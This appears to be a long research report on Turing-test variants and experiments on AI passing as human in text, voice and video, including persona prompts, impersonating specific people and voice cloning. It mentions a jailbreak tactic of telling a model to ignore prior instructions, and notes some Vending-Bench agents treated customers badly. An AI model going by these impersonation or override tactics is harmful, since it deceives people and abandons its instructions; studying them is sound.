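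Suleyman's test judges an AI by the money it makes rather than by exams. The AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million, which would involve finding a product, getting it made and selling it online (Fortune, 2023). *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he specified that the AI must do this legally. That is a sensible addition, since some of the best scorers on Vending-Bench treated their customers badly.

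The test is still a poor measure of competence if a single success counts. An agent could pass one time in ten by putting all the money on a fair bet that returns ten times the stake. If ten agents each made a separate bet like this, the chance that at least one would pass is 65%. The test is also too hard for most people. Luna started its shop with the same sum and lost money, but an ordinary shopkeeper wouldn't have made $1 million either.

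Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "economic Turing test" that is closer to this report's subject, because it covers both doing a job and being mistaken for a person. Transcripts Wiki's *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* summarises the test. An employer contracts an agent for a month, and if the agent then turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job. Mann would consider AI transformative once a machine could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. A million jobs at £60,000 would therefore count as much as two million at £30,000.

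A month is long enough for a forgotten attendance policy or a wrong purchase order to have consequences. But the employer isn't trying to find out whether the worker is an AI, and may tolerate behaviour that a suspicious interrogator would treat as evidence. A bad human contractor can also last a month, so it matters a lot whether the employer is satisfied or just hasn't noticed anything wrong.

| Test | Talk | Work | Body | What the machine has to achieve |
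|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Yes | No | No | Mislead the interrogator as often as a man does |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Yes | No | No | Convince two of three judges and rank among the people |
| Total Turing Test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Do everything people do, in a way people can't tell apart |
| Employment test | If the job needs it | Yes | For some jobs | Do the job acceptably |
| Suleyman's test | With suppliers and customers | Yes | No | Make $900,000 |
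| Economic Turing test | If the job needs it | Yes | For some jobs | Satisfy an employer who doesn't know it is a machine |

Nilsson's and Suleyman's tests measure operational competence, not resemblance to a person, so the machine doesn't have to hide what it is. The receptionist would pass by doing the job, even if everyone knew from the start that it was a machine.

### Block's lookup machine

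In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a typed test without any intelligence. Its programmers would write out every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. When the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began the same way and give the next line, so the programmers would have done all the thinking.

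Such a machine couldn't exist in practice. A five-minute conversation might run to 1,000 characters, and English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so the machine would have to store something like 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, conversations. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block knew this. He wanted to show that behaviour alone can't define intelligence, because the way something produces its answers also matters.

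Block's objection seems right as a point about definitions, because a perfect record of someone else's answers isn't thought. But a test can be good evidence of thought without defining it. Any machine we could build would have to work out most of its replies, since it couldn't store them. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) develops this reply formally. The problem Block describes does occur on a small scale, as when GPT-5.2 recalled a programmer's exact fix on SWE-bench Verified. The remedy in both cases is to ask something nobody could have written down in advance.

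### French's questions

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test is too hard. In his version, the interrogator asks how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well a pile of dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. People answer such questions easily, using associations formed over a lifetime of experiences such as eating cereal and playing in leaves. The interrogator polls a sample of people beforehand and checks whether the human or the machine gives more typical answers.

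French took the argument further in *Peeking Behind the Screen*. He wrote that only something that had lived a human life in a body nearly identical to ours could pass a rigorous test, and that the test is therefore useless as a measure of intelligence. He compared it to certifying people as strong only if they can lift a rock weighing many tonnes. Anyone who lifted the rock would be strong, but nobody would qualify.

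French assumed that a machine could get these associations only by living. But people have written about a great deal of their experience, and a language model has processed more remarks about cereal names and dead leaves than any person could read. It may well give typical ratings without having tasted anything. People also disagree about Flugblogs, so the interrogator learns very little from a single answer. If each question gave a 55% chance of a correct identification, the interrogator would need about 270 questions to be 95% sure, by the earlier arithmetic.

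His argument is still good against machines that have to pass every possible test. An interrogator with survey data, a stopwatch and unlimited time would have a large advantage over the average one in Turing's game.

### Is imitation the wrong goal?

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI researchers shouldn't try to build machines that imitate people. A machine may be most useful where it differs from us, as a calculator is. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) fears that machines designed to replace human workers would leave those workers without bargaining power and concentrate wealth among the machines' owners, an outcome he calls the "Turing Trap".

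Many others have criticized the test. Scientific American (2017) said that passing it was more a matter of deception than intelligence, and called for a range of tests that included assembling flat-pack furniture. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that experts who met for the test's 75th anniversary considered it a poor measure of today's systems. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) found it paradoxical that people who think the test has led AI astray often demand an even more ambitious one.

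Imitation has something to do with ability. When Mitropolsky and colleagues scored nine models on how well they imitated and unmasked one another, the ranking was broadly the same as on ordinary benchmarks. But a test measures the abilities that the judge chooses to examine. The judges in that study were models, and 62.6% of the games with any classifiable questions included some about logic, science, coding or other substantive topics. In recent tests with human judges, only 3% of conversations involved logic or maths.

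Whether people can tell an AI from a person matters in practice, whatever one thinks of imitation as a research goal. Someone replying to a message from a supposed supplier wants to know whether a person wrote it, even if the answer reveals nothing about intelligence.

### Machines that are too good

A judge may also recognise a machine because it is better than a person. Turing conceded that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. He thought a machine could avoid being recognised this way by making deliberate mistakes. In one of his examples, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

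To pass as a person, a current model would have to hide many more such advantages. It can answer in five languages, write a page in seconds and stay patient at any hour. If an agent sorted out 2,000 late orders without an error, that alone would show it wasn't a person. Failing a Turing test is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks some human ability, and a machine that passes may have several superhuman abilities it did not show.

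One solution is to ask whether the judge can find anything a person does better, and to ignore differences in the machine's favour. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already work like this, since neither requires the AI's work to look human. That question is more useful to someone who wants the hubs delivered, but the machine's ability to seem ordinary still matters to anyone worried about impostors.

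### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of "human-level" AI depend on which of these tests the question includes. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has two well-known questions on the subject. For the first "weakly general" AI, a single system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
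- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. In late July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters for this question was 23 August 2028.

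That date seems late, since the system mostly has to pass school exams and current models solve research-level mathematics. The question's requirements may explain some of the delay. Nobody won the $25,000 silver award in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition. It was last held in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable test. It might also be harder to prove that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT exams than to get it to pass one.

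The "first general AI system" has to meet stricter conditions. It must:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test by text, images and audio files, with judges who ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, when fitted with suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
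- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

About 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032 for this question. A single system has to meet every condition, so the date depends on the condition that takes longest to meet.

These conditions cover a long conversation, a physical task and two exams, but not work in Nilsson's or Mann's sense. Building the model car takes many steps and some ability to recover from mistakes, but no misleading email arrives halfway through. A system could meet the conditions of both Metaculus questions and still be unable to deal with the late wheel hubs.

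The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts predict, asks its panel about a much more demanding standard. It defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Together, the expert figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

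At the other extreme, Mann thought a machine was likely to pass his economic test by 2027 or 2028, according to Lenny's Newsletter, which interviewed him in 2025. He works for a company that sells such machines, and his test, which covers half of all jobs weighted by pay, is easier to pass than one covering every non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect the exam-like conditions to be met earlier than the panel does, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the month-long contract, because benchmark scores have often risen well before agents could do the corresponding work.

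## Can AI pass as a person in a text conversation with a stranger?

Some language models can pass as people in a short typed conversation if they are told to play a suitable character. In the best-known experiments, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. But its messages still differed from a person's in ways that the judges overlooked or misread and that software can often detect.

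### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) was first released as a preprint in 2025. In the test, an interrogator chats on a split screen with two witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to seem human. The screen looks like an ordinary messaging app, and messages are limited to 300 characters. The software delays the machine's replies according to their length, because instant answers would reveal that it is a machine. After five minutes, the interrogator decides which witness is the person and explains why.

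The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation, so interrogators typically judged each witness on about four replies.

Some models got a short prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rules of the game, and some recent news. Others got a *persona prompt*, which added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

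The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
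| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The last column comes from a later experiment with 205 online participants and 396 games, in which nobody could stop before 15 minutes were up. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. We can't tell whether GPT-5's lower win rate is due to the model or the extra time. LLaMa and ELIZA, which were in both experiments, did worse with online participants when the games were longer. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that more time helps interrogators a little. Even with the extra time, interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human more often than they picked the actual person.

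The students were better interrogators than the online participants, perhaps because they were talking to fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or places to eat on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a real student in 69% of games.

### What the win rates mean

A win rate of 50% could mean that the machine is very like a person or that the interrogators weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for the second possibility. ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that recognises keywords and fits them into ready-made replies, so an attentive interrogator should be able to spot it. Interrogators did so in 77% of the five-minute games, which shows that they weren't simply guessing.

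ELIZA is easy to spot, though, so this is a weak test of whether interrogators would notice subtler differences. The result for GPT-4o is more reassuring, because interrogators caught it slightly more often than ELIZA when it had the short prompt, even though it writes fluently. Some who were fooled by ELIZA said they hadn't expected an AI to be so rude.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This makes the test easier to pass in a small study, where chance has more influence. For a win rate *w* near one half, measured over *n* independent games, the 95% margin of error is roughly

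$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

LLaMa with the persona prompt won 45% of its 108 games against students, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt won 42% of its 76 games against online participants. This was not significantly below chance, but the same win rate over 200 games would have been.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with the persona prompt doesn't have this problem, because it is far above 50%. But it also means that GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a person in the strict sense. Interrogators were responding to a real difference between the witnesses, and they usually took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

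Jones and Bergen acknowledge this, but reply that people differ too. If two people competed, the livelier one might win most of the games, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. They think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old introvert.

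### What interrogators asked

Turing's example questions involved arithmetic, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's job or day, for example. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning.

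Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting a model to abandon its instructions. A common jailbreak is to tell the model to ignore everything it was told before. Few interrogators used either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so we can't be sure that the approaches themselves helped.

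Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at identifying the AI. A model can describe being in love or the feeling of wind on the face because its training text contains many descriptions of both. This is some evidence against Robert French's view that only something that had lived a human life could pass, although these interrogators didn't use the kind of questions he had in mind, which people would have answered in a survey beforehand.

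When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said they just had a feeling. Interrogators were more accurate when they judged by how directly a witness dealt with questions, or by something the witness didn't know. One correctly judged a witness to be human because the witness had failed to answer something "that any AI should know".

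### Hiding knowledge

Ignorance therefore counted in a witness's favour, which is awkward for a test that Turing proposed for studying machine intelligence. Some of the qualities that helped GPT-4.5 win would make it a bad buyer of wheel hubs, because a buyer has to be able to answer a manager's question about the cancellation clause.

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, so instructions written by people made the difference between failing and passing. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, because ELIZA also depends on instructions written by people, a model with no prompt would admit to being an AI, and a developer could train a model to behave this way by default.

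The researchers are right that the model and its prompt passed as a system, but they concede that the models couldn't easily work out for themselves how to seem human. The short prompt gave GPT-4.5 a goal and useful background, and the persona prompt gave it instructions for reaching that goal, so the researchers did part of what this report calls operational work.

If an interrogator judges mainly by style, a model that writes in slang can beat a student who writes in careful sentences, even if the student's answers are better in every other way. This weakens Jones and Bergen's further argument that superficial tricks can't fully explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person.

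### A character written by the model

For a Finnish experiment from May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the setup to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. ChatGPT produced a prompt for playing a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, sometimes forgets details and avoids lists and overly balanced arguments. They used this prompt in every game, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

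The researchers expected judges to identify the model, because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Yet in the final verdicts of 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

The study is too small to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine, since judges who are right about two-thirds of the time could plausibly produce the same result. Matching the length of the human's answers also removed a clue that judges might have used. But the experiment suggests that a newer model can come up with a workable character when asked to. Jones and Bergen's short prompt didn't include that request.

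Judges went wrong most often when they relied on language. In 23 rounds of questions, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose an answer with a missing comma and a casual verb form over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models.

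In earlier experiments where people posed as members of a group, language helped identify the impostors because they tended to get the group's way of speaking wrong. A language model may get it right and make mistakes elsewhere. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test in which a model had to pass as a rock climber. It knew the slang and the facts, but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

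### Tests with one witness or a group

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. This is usually easier for the machine because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. The format also gives no clue about how common machines are, and an interrogator who assumes that nearly every witness is human will judge most machines to be human.

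*Who are you?* (2026) reports that in a two-party test by Jones and Bergen, their most successful prompt for GPT-4 convinced interrogators that it was human in 49.7% of conversations, while real people convinced them in 66%. In a later two-party test that used a particular persona, interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. Jones and Bergen report that in earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

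The largest two-party test was Human or Not, an online game from 2023. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. More than 1.5 million people had over 10 million anonymous two-minute chats in the first month. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a machine. The machines used invented life stories and slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game.

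With that many conversations, chance barely affects the percentages. But the models are now several generations old, and people playing a quick game for fun may not try as hard as someone who suspects a fraud. The short messages and strict turn-taking also gave players little opportunity to follow up on an odd answer.

The Turing Hotel, Di Maio and colleagues' own experiment, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into three-minute group chats, four to a room. Everyone then had to say which of the others were human. The agents ran on small, freely available models that were much weaker than GPT-4.5, and the weakness was often noticeable. People wrote about five words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents.

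The human judges' accuracy of 72% is hard to interpret because the paper describes the scoring in two ways. The text says that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the people in the room and nobody else, in which case guessing would score 12.5%. But the caption of the results chart describes scoring each participant separately, which would make 72% less impressive. Half of the participants whom the judges labelled as human were machines, so under that scoring a judge who called everyone a machine would have been equally accurate. The judges still identified 66% of the people, so they had some ability to tell people from machines.

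People may also be relying on out-of-date clues. In the written-answer study by Zhao and colleagues, which involved 3,824 people, judges' sensitivity when picking the human answer was 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers were not longer, but judges still gave weight to length. They made little use of the better clues, which were GPT-5's denser punctuation and rarer typing errors. GPT-5 came closer to human writing than GPT-4 did without being told to imitate a person in each answer.

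### Can language models spot a machine?

In some versions of the test, newer language models are better than people at identifying the human witness. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness was the person. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while the original interrogators were right in 54.6% of the same games.

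The persona prompt fooled the models too, though less than it fooled people.

| Judge | Accuracy without persona | Accuracy with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, did better than any of them, with 89.4% overall, and the persona prompt made little difference to it. The detector looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models, so the persona had changed how human the machine's messages seemed without removing these patterns. This is further evidence that the models which passed Jones and Bergen's test were not strictly indistinguishable from people. A simple program that compared word frequencies did no better than guessing, so the difference isn't just vocabulary.

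However, GPTZero was right in only 59% of games with ELIZA, which both leading language models spotted every time. Anyone who follows the conversation can tell that ELIZA is a machine, but its replies don't have the statistical patterns of a modern model's text. GPTZero might miss a new kind of model for the same reason.

The models also had an advantage over the interrogators, because they came out later than the machines they were judging and may have seen similar text in training. But the models couldn't ask their own questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who only read transcripts were all less accurate than live interrogators.

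Asking their own questions didn't help language models spot machines in a Université Paris Cité study described in Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*. Seven models each questioned one hidden witness at a time, asking up to ten questions per test. They correctly recognised people in 123 of 140 tests, but caught only 3 of 49 machines that had minimal instructions to act human and none that had a detailed persona.

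Those 123 correct answers are weak evidence that the models could tell people from machines, because overall they judged about 97% of the machines and 88% of the people to be human. Machines with personas gave answers averaging 39 words, and people averaged 38, so length did not help distinguish them.

The Paris judges may have done so much worse than those in Inverse Turing Bench because they saw only one witness at a time, and a judge who compares two witnesses can't call both human. The Paris judges were also older models, which Qubit dates to roughly the spring and summer of 2025. Older models did badly in Inverse Turing Bench as well, where GPT-4 was right 48% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 60%.

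Zhao and colleagues found similar progress. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer, it usually picked the one GPT-4 had written, whereas GPT-5 was far better than people at the same task. But GPT-5 couldn't reliably explain its choices. For example, its explanations listed detail as a sign of an AI, but it was more likely to pick an answer as human if it was more detailed. Someone who relied on GPT-5's explanations to learn how to spot AI would learn some wrong rules.

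### Experts, incentives and longer conversations

Most of the people in these experiments were students or volunteers with no training in spotting machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests should recruit experts in AI or psychology, reward interrogators for being right, let them practise with feedback and last an hour or more. None of their experiments did any of this. Some of the Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but they were far less demanding than an hour of close questioning, because the judges asked only about five questions on average and had to answer another judge's questions at the same time.

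Practice might help people tell an AI from a person, but the evidence from chatbot users is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer when asked to find the AI, but no better when asked to find the human. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots or knowing more about language models. Everyday chatbot use isn't the same as training, though, because it doesn't show people which messages from strangers were written by a machine.

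A longer conversation also gives a machine more chances to make a mistake that would expose it. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of containing one. The machine would get through the four replies of a typical five-minute game without such a mistake 96% of the time, and the eleven of a 15-minute game 90% of the time. At the same pace, each two-hour interview in the bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil would contain about 88 replies, and the machine would get through a whole interview only 41% of the time. Nobody knows the real rate, and an interrogator might miss the mistake, but a model with a high win rate after five minutes could still do badly over two hours.

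## Can AI pass as a person to acquaintances, by voice and video, or in a body?

Jones and Bergen's interrogators had never met the witnesses, so the machine had to seem like a person but not like anyone in particular. Friends of the person being imitated are harder to fool because they know that person's writing style and history. A judge who can also hear or see the witness has even more to check.

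### Imitating a particular person

*Who are you?*, published in November 2026, introduces the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats with two people in the same room. One is the interrogator's friend, called the *target*, and the other also knows the target and pretends to be them. After ten minutes at most, the interrogator has to say which one is the target.

The game's rules require everyone to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and a player who asks personal questions unrelated to it forfeits the prize money. The researchers wanted to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would make the game trivial. The game therefore tests whether an impersonator can sound like the target, but hardly tests whether it knows what the target knows.

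The researchers first ran the game without AI. Ten groups of three student friends played three rounds each, swapping roles. Interrogators picked the target in 17 of 30 games, or 57%, which is close enough to half that they may have been guessing. Yet they reported an average confidence of 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong.

Close friendship may help both sides. The interrogator was wrong in every round in the group with the strongest friendships, but right in every round in the two next-closest groups. Each group played only three rounds, so this could easily be luck.

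For the AI version, the paper's lead author made himself the target. He collected 434,085 messages from ten years of conversations on six platforms, took a 120-question personality test, described his own writing style and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. The researchers did not train a model on this material. Whenever someone posted, their software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the personality scores, style notes and autobiography. The software then delayed the reply and typed it out slowly. Each reply took about 25 seconds in total, close to the human median of 26, and cost about four cents in model fees.

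Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 10 games, the system competed against a friend imitating the author, and interrogators took the system for the author in 7. In another 20 games, it competed against the author himself, and interrogators correctly chose him in 13.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. If interrogators had tossed a coin in each of the first ten games, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3, in either direction, would be

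$$2\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{352}{1024} \approx 0.34$$

The same calculation for 13 out of 20 gives 0.26. To meet the usual 5% standard, one side would have had to win 9 of the 10 games, or 15 of the 20. If the author's friends really could pick him out 65% of the time, researchers would need about 85 games to have a good chance of detecting it.

So the study doesn't establish that the system imitates the author better than his friends do. It also doesn't establish whether interrogators can tell the system from the author, since the 13 wins in twenty games are compatible with interrogators being right anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. The author was answering two chats at once in those games, which may have made him write less like himself.

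At the end, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player was an AI. We don't know how many would have said so if all the players had been human.

The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The system copied the author's style but overdid it, with too many emojis and the same slangy greeting three times in one chat. It opened a conversation with one of his favourite phrases, which he usually saves for the end. One friend called the other player incompetent, got no reaction, and found this suspicious because the author would have argued back. Another recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but did not respond to it.

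The system rarely made up facts about the author, but it also rarely used the true ones it had. Luna's forgotten attendance policy was a similar failure. The system also repeated itself, although its instructions banned repeated messages. The lack of argument may be partly due to the researchers' instruction to stay on topic. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so a current one might do better on all these points.

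### What friends notice and strangers don't

Two other studies tested imitations on people who knew the person being imitated. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) built impostors from an individual's own messages. The best ones combined *fine-tuning* (further training on that person's writing) with a system for looking up memories. In blind conversations, participants took these impostors for the real person 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best system given only instructions. One of the successful models, Llama-3.1-8B, is small enough to run on a good home computer.

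*Who are you?* reports that the judges in that study talked to one partner at a time, so the 44% should be compared with how often judges accept the real person, not with 50%.

*Individual Turing Test* (2026) directly compared friends with strangers as judges of imitated messages. Using about a decade of a volunteer's private messages, the researchers had several systems write replies in the volunteer's place. Judges rated how plausible each reply was, including the volunteer's real one. The five strangers chose some imitations at least as often as the real replies. The seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often, and significantly more often than the best imitation (p = 0.006).

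Five strangers are too few to show that strangers can't tell the difference. The acquaintances' preference is unlikely to be chance, though, and it makes sense, because a reply can sound human and still be something the person being imitated would never write. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style, while looking up old messages was better at opinions and preferences, so an impostor might need both.

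That study's result is compatible with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the author's friends couldn't reliably pick him out, even though the acquaintances in the study appeared to do better. A true success rate of 65% or even 80% would fit the game's 13 wins in 20. The game's rules also kept interrogators on the subject of the elephant, which gave friends much less to recognise than messages about real life do.

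An AI can also sound like someone without deciding as they would. Researchers have built *digital twins*, language models that receive a lot of information about one person and then answer questions in that person's place. Peng and colleagues tested twins based on more than 500 survey answers per person, in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. According to the summary in *Who are you?*, the twins' answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they copied. A model with no information about the individual did only modestly worse.

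Squaring the correlation of 0.20 gives 0.04, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. This slightly understates how well they did, because people don't answer the same question identically every time. If people's answers this month had a correlation of 0.6 with their answers last month, even a perfect twin could be expected to reach only 0.6, and 0.20 is a third of that.

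A twin can fail in this way and still look realistic. If the twin of every 40-year-old engineer gave the average answer for 40-year-old engineers, the twins would predict the results of a survey of engineers quite well. But a twin like this would be no use to a company that wanted a copy of its head of purchasing to decide what to do about the late wheel hubs.

### Cloned voices

Most people treat a voice as strong evidence of identity, so a copied voice is useful to an impostor. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people recordings of real speakers and AI copies of their voices. Listeners judged a copy and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a copied voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

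Those listeners heard short recordings and couldn't ask the voice anything. A telephone call is harder for a machine, because it has to work out quickly what to say as well as how to say it. People also time their speech closely. They murmur agreement while the other person talks, and they can tell a pause for thought from the end of a sentence.

Most talking systems have handled this badly because they work in three steps. One program waits for the speaker to finish and turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Each step adds delay, and the text leaves out any hesitation or irritation in the speaker's voice.

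### A one-minute video call

In October 2026, the American start-up Tavus announced a video system. Tavus' *Griffin* calls it the first model to pass a real-time Turing test by video, because 48% of people who talked to it for one minute believed it was a real person. Tavus ran the test itself and sells this kind of technology, so this is not an independent finding.

Griffin is *full-duplex*, meaning it keeps listening and watching while it speaks. Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026) describes two components. One follows the other person's voice and picture and decides, more than once a second, whether to speak, wait or react. The other turns those decisions into a moving face and a voice, so the avatar can nod or change its expression while someone is still talking. Griffin can also copy a voice from a ten-second recording.

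Of the 54 people in the test, 26 (48%) said they had talked to a person. Only 1 of 41 had said so about Tavus's previous system under similar conditions. With 54 people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be between 35% and 61%. The improvement over the previous system is too large to be chance.

What the participants knew matters more than the sample size. Tavus recruited them in the US and Europe and told them they would be talking to another participant, according to ASCII.jp's *AIと1分間ビデオ通話、48％が「人間」と判断* (2026). El Imparcial's *Una nueva IA consigue engañar a 26 de 54 personas* (2026) reports that the assigned topic was what they were looking forward to that year, and that only after the call did Tavus ask whether the other party was human or a machine.

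This was an easy test for a machine in most respects. Nobody was looking for an AI, the topic was pleasant and predictable, and a minute is barely enough for two or three exchanges. Yet 28 of the 54 people concluded that they hadn't met a human being, even though they had been told they would. A real person would presumably have convinced nearly everyone. Without a human comparison, the 48% result isn't evidence that Griffin is hard to tell from a person, and its closeness to 50% is a coincidence.

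The result is better evidence of how an unsuspecting person reacts. More than half of the participants told Tavus they had never considered that they might not be talking to a person. Fewer than half said afterwards that it was a person, so a few must have changed their minds when they heard the question. Those who became suspicious during the call usually did so within the first 20 seconds, so getting through the opening without raising doubts seems to be a large part of passing as a person.

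On an Nvidia benchmark for face-to-face AI, Griffin scored 3.83 out of 5 for its behaviour on screen and 3.73 for perception, compared with 3.92 and 4.20 for people. It is apparently better at looking attentive than at noticing things. But a language model gave these scores, and people may notice different faults. Mediasat reports that only a limited group of testers can use the system for now, and that Tavus plans to add a notice telling people they are talking to an AI before releasing it more widely.

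### Six tasks in language and vision

Conversation is only one way a machine can behave like a person. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested six such ways in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then had 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decide whether responses came from a person or a machine, in a total of 72,191 tests.

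The table shows how often human judges recognised a machine's response as a machine's. The figures for the last three tasks come from Antipov (2026), *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*.

| Task | What the judge saw | Machine responses recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | A caption for a photograph | 46% |
| Word association | The first word that came to mind after a cue | 47% |
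| Conversation | A written conversation between two parties | 47% |
| Object detection | The objects somebody named in a picture | 63% |
| Colour estimation | The main colour somebody named in a picture | 61% |
| Attention | Dots showing where somebody's gaze moved across a picture | 50% |

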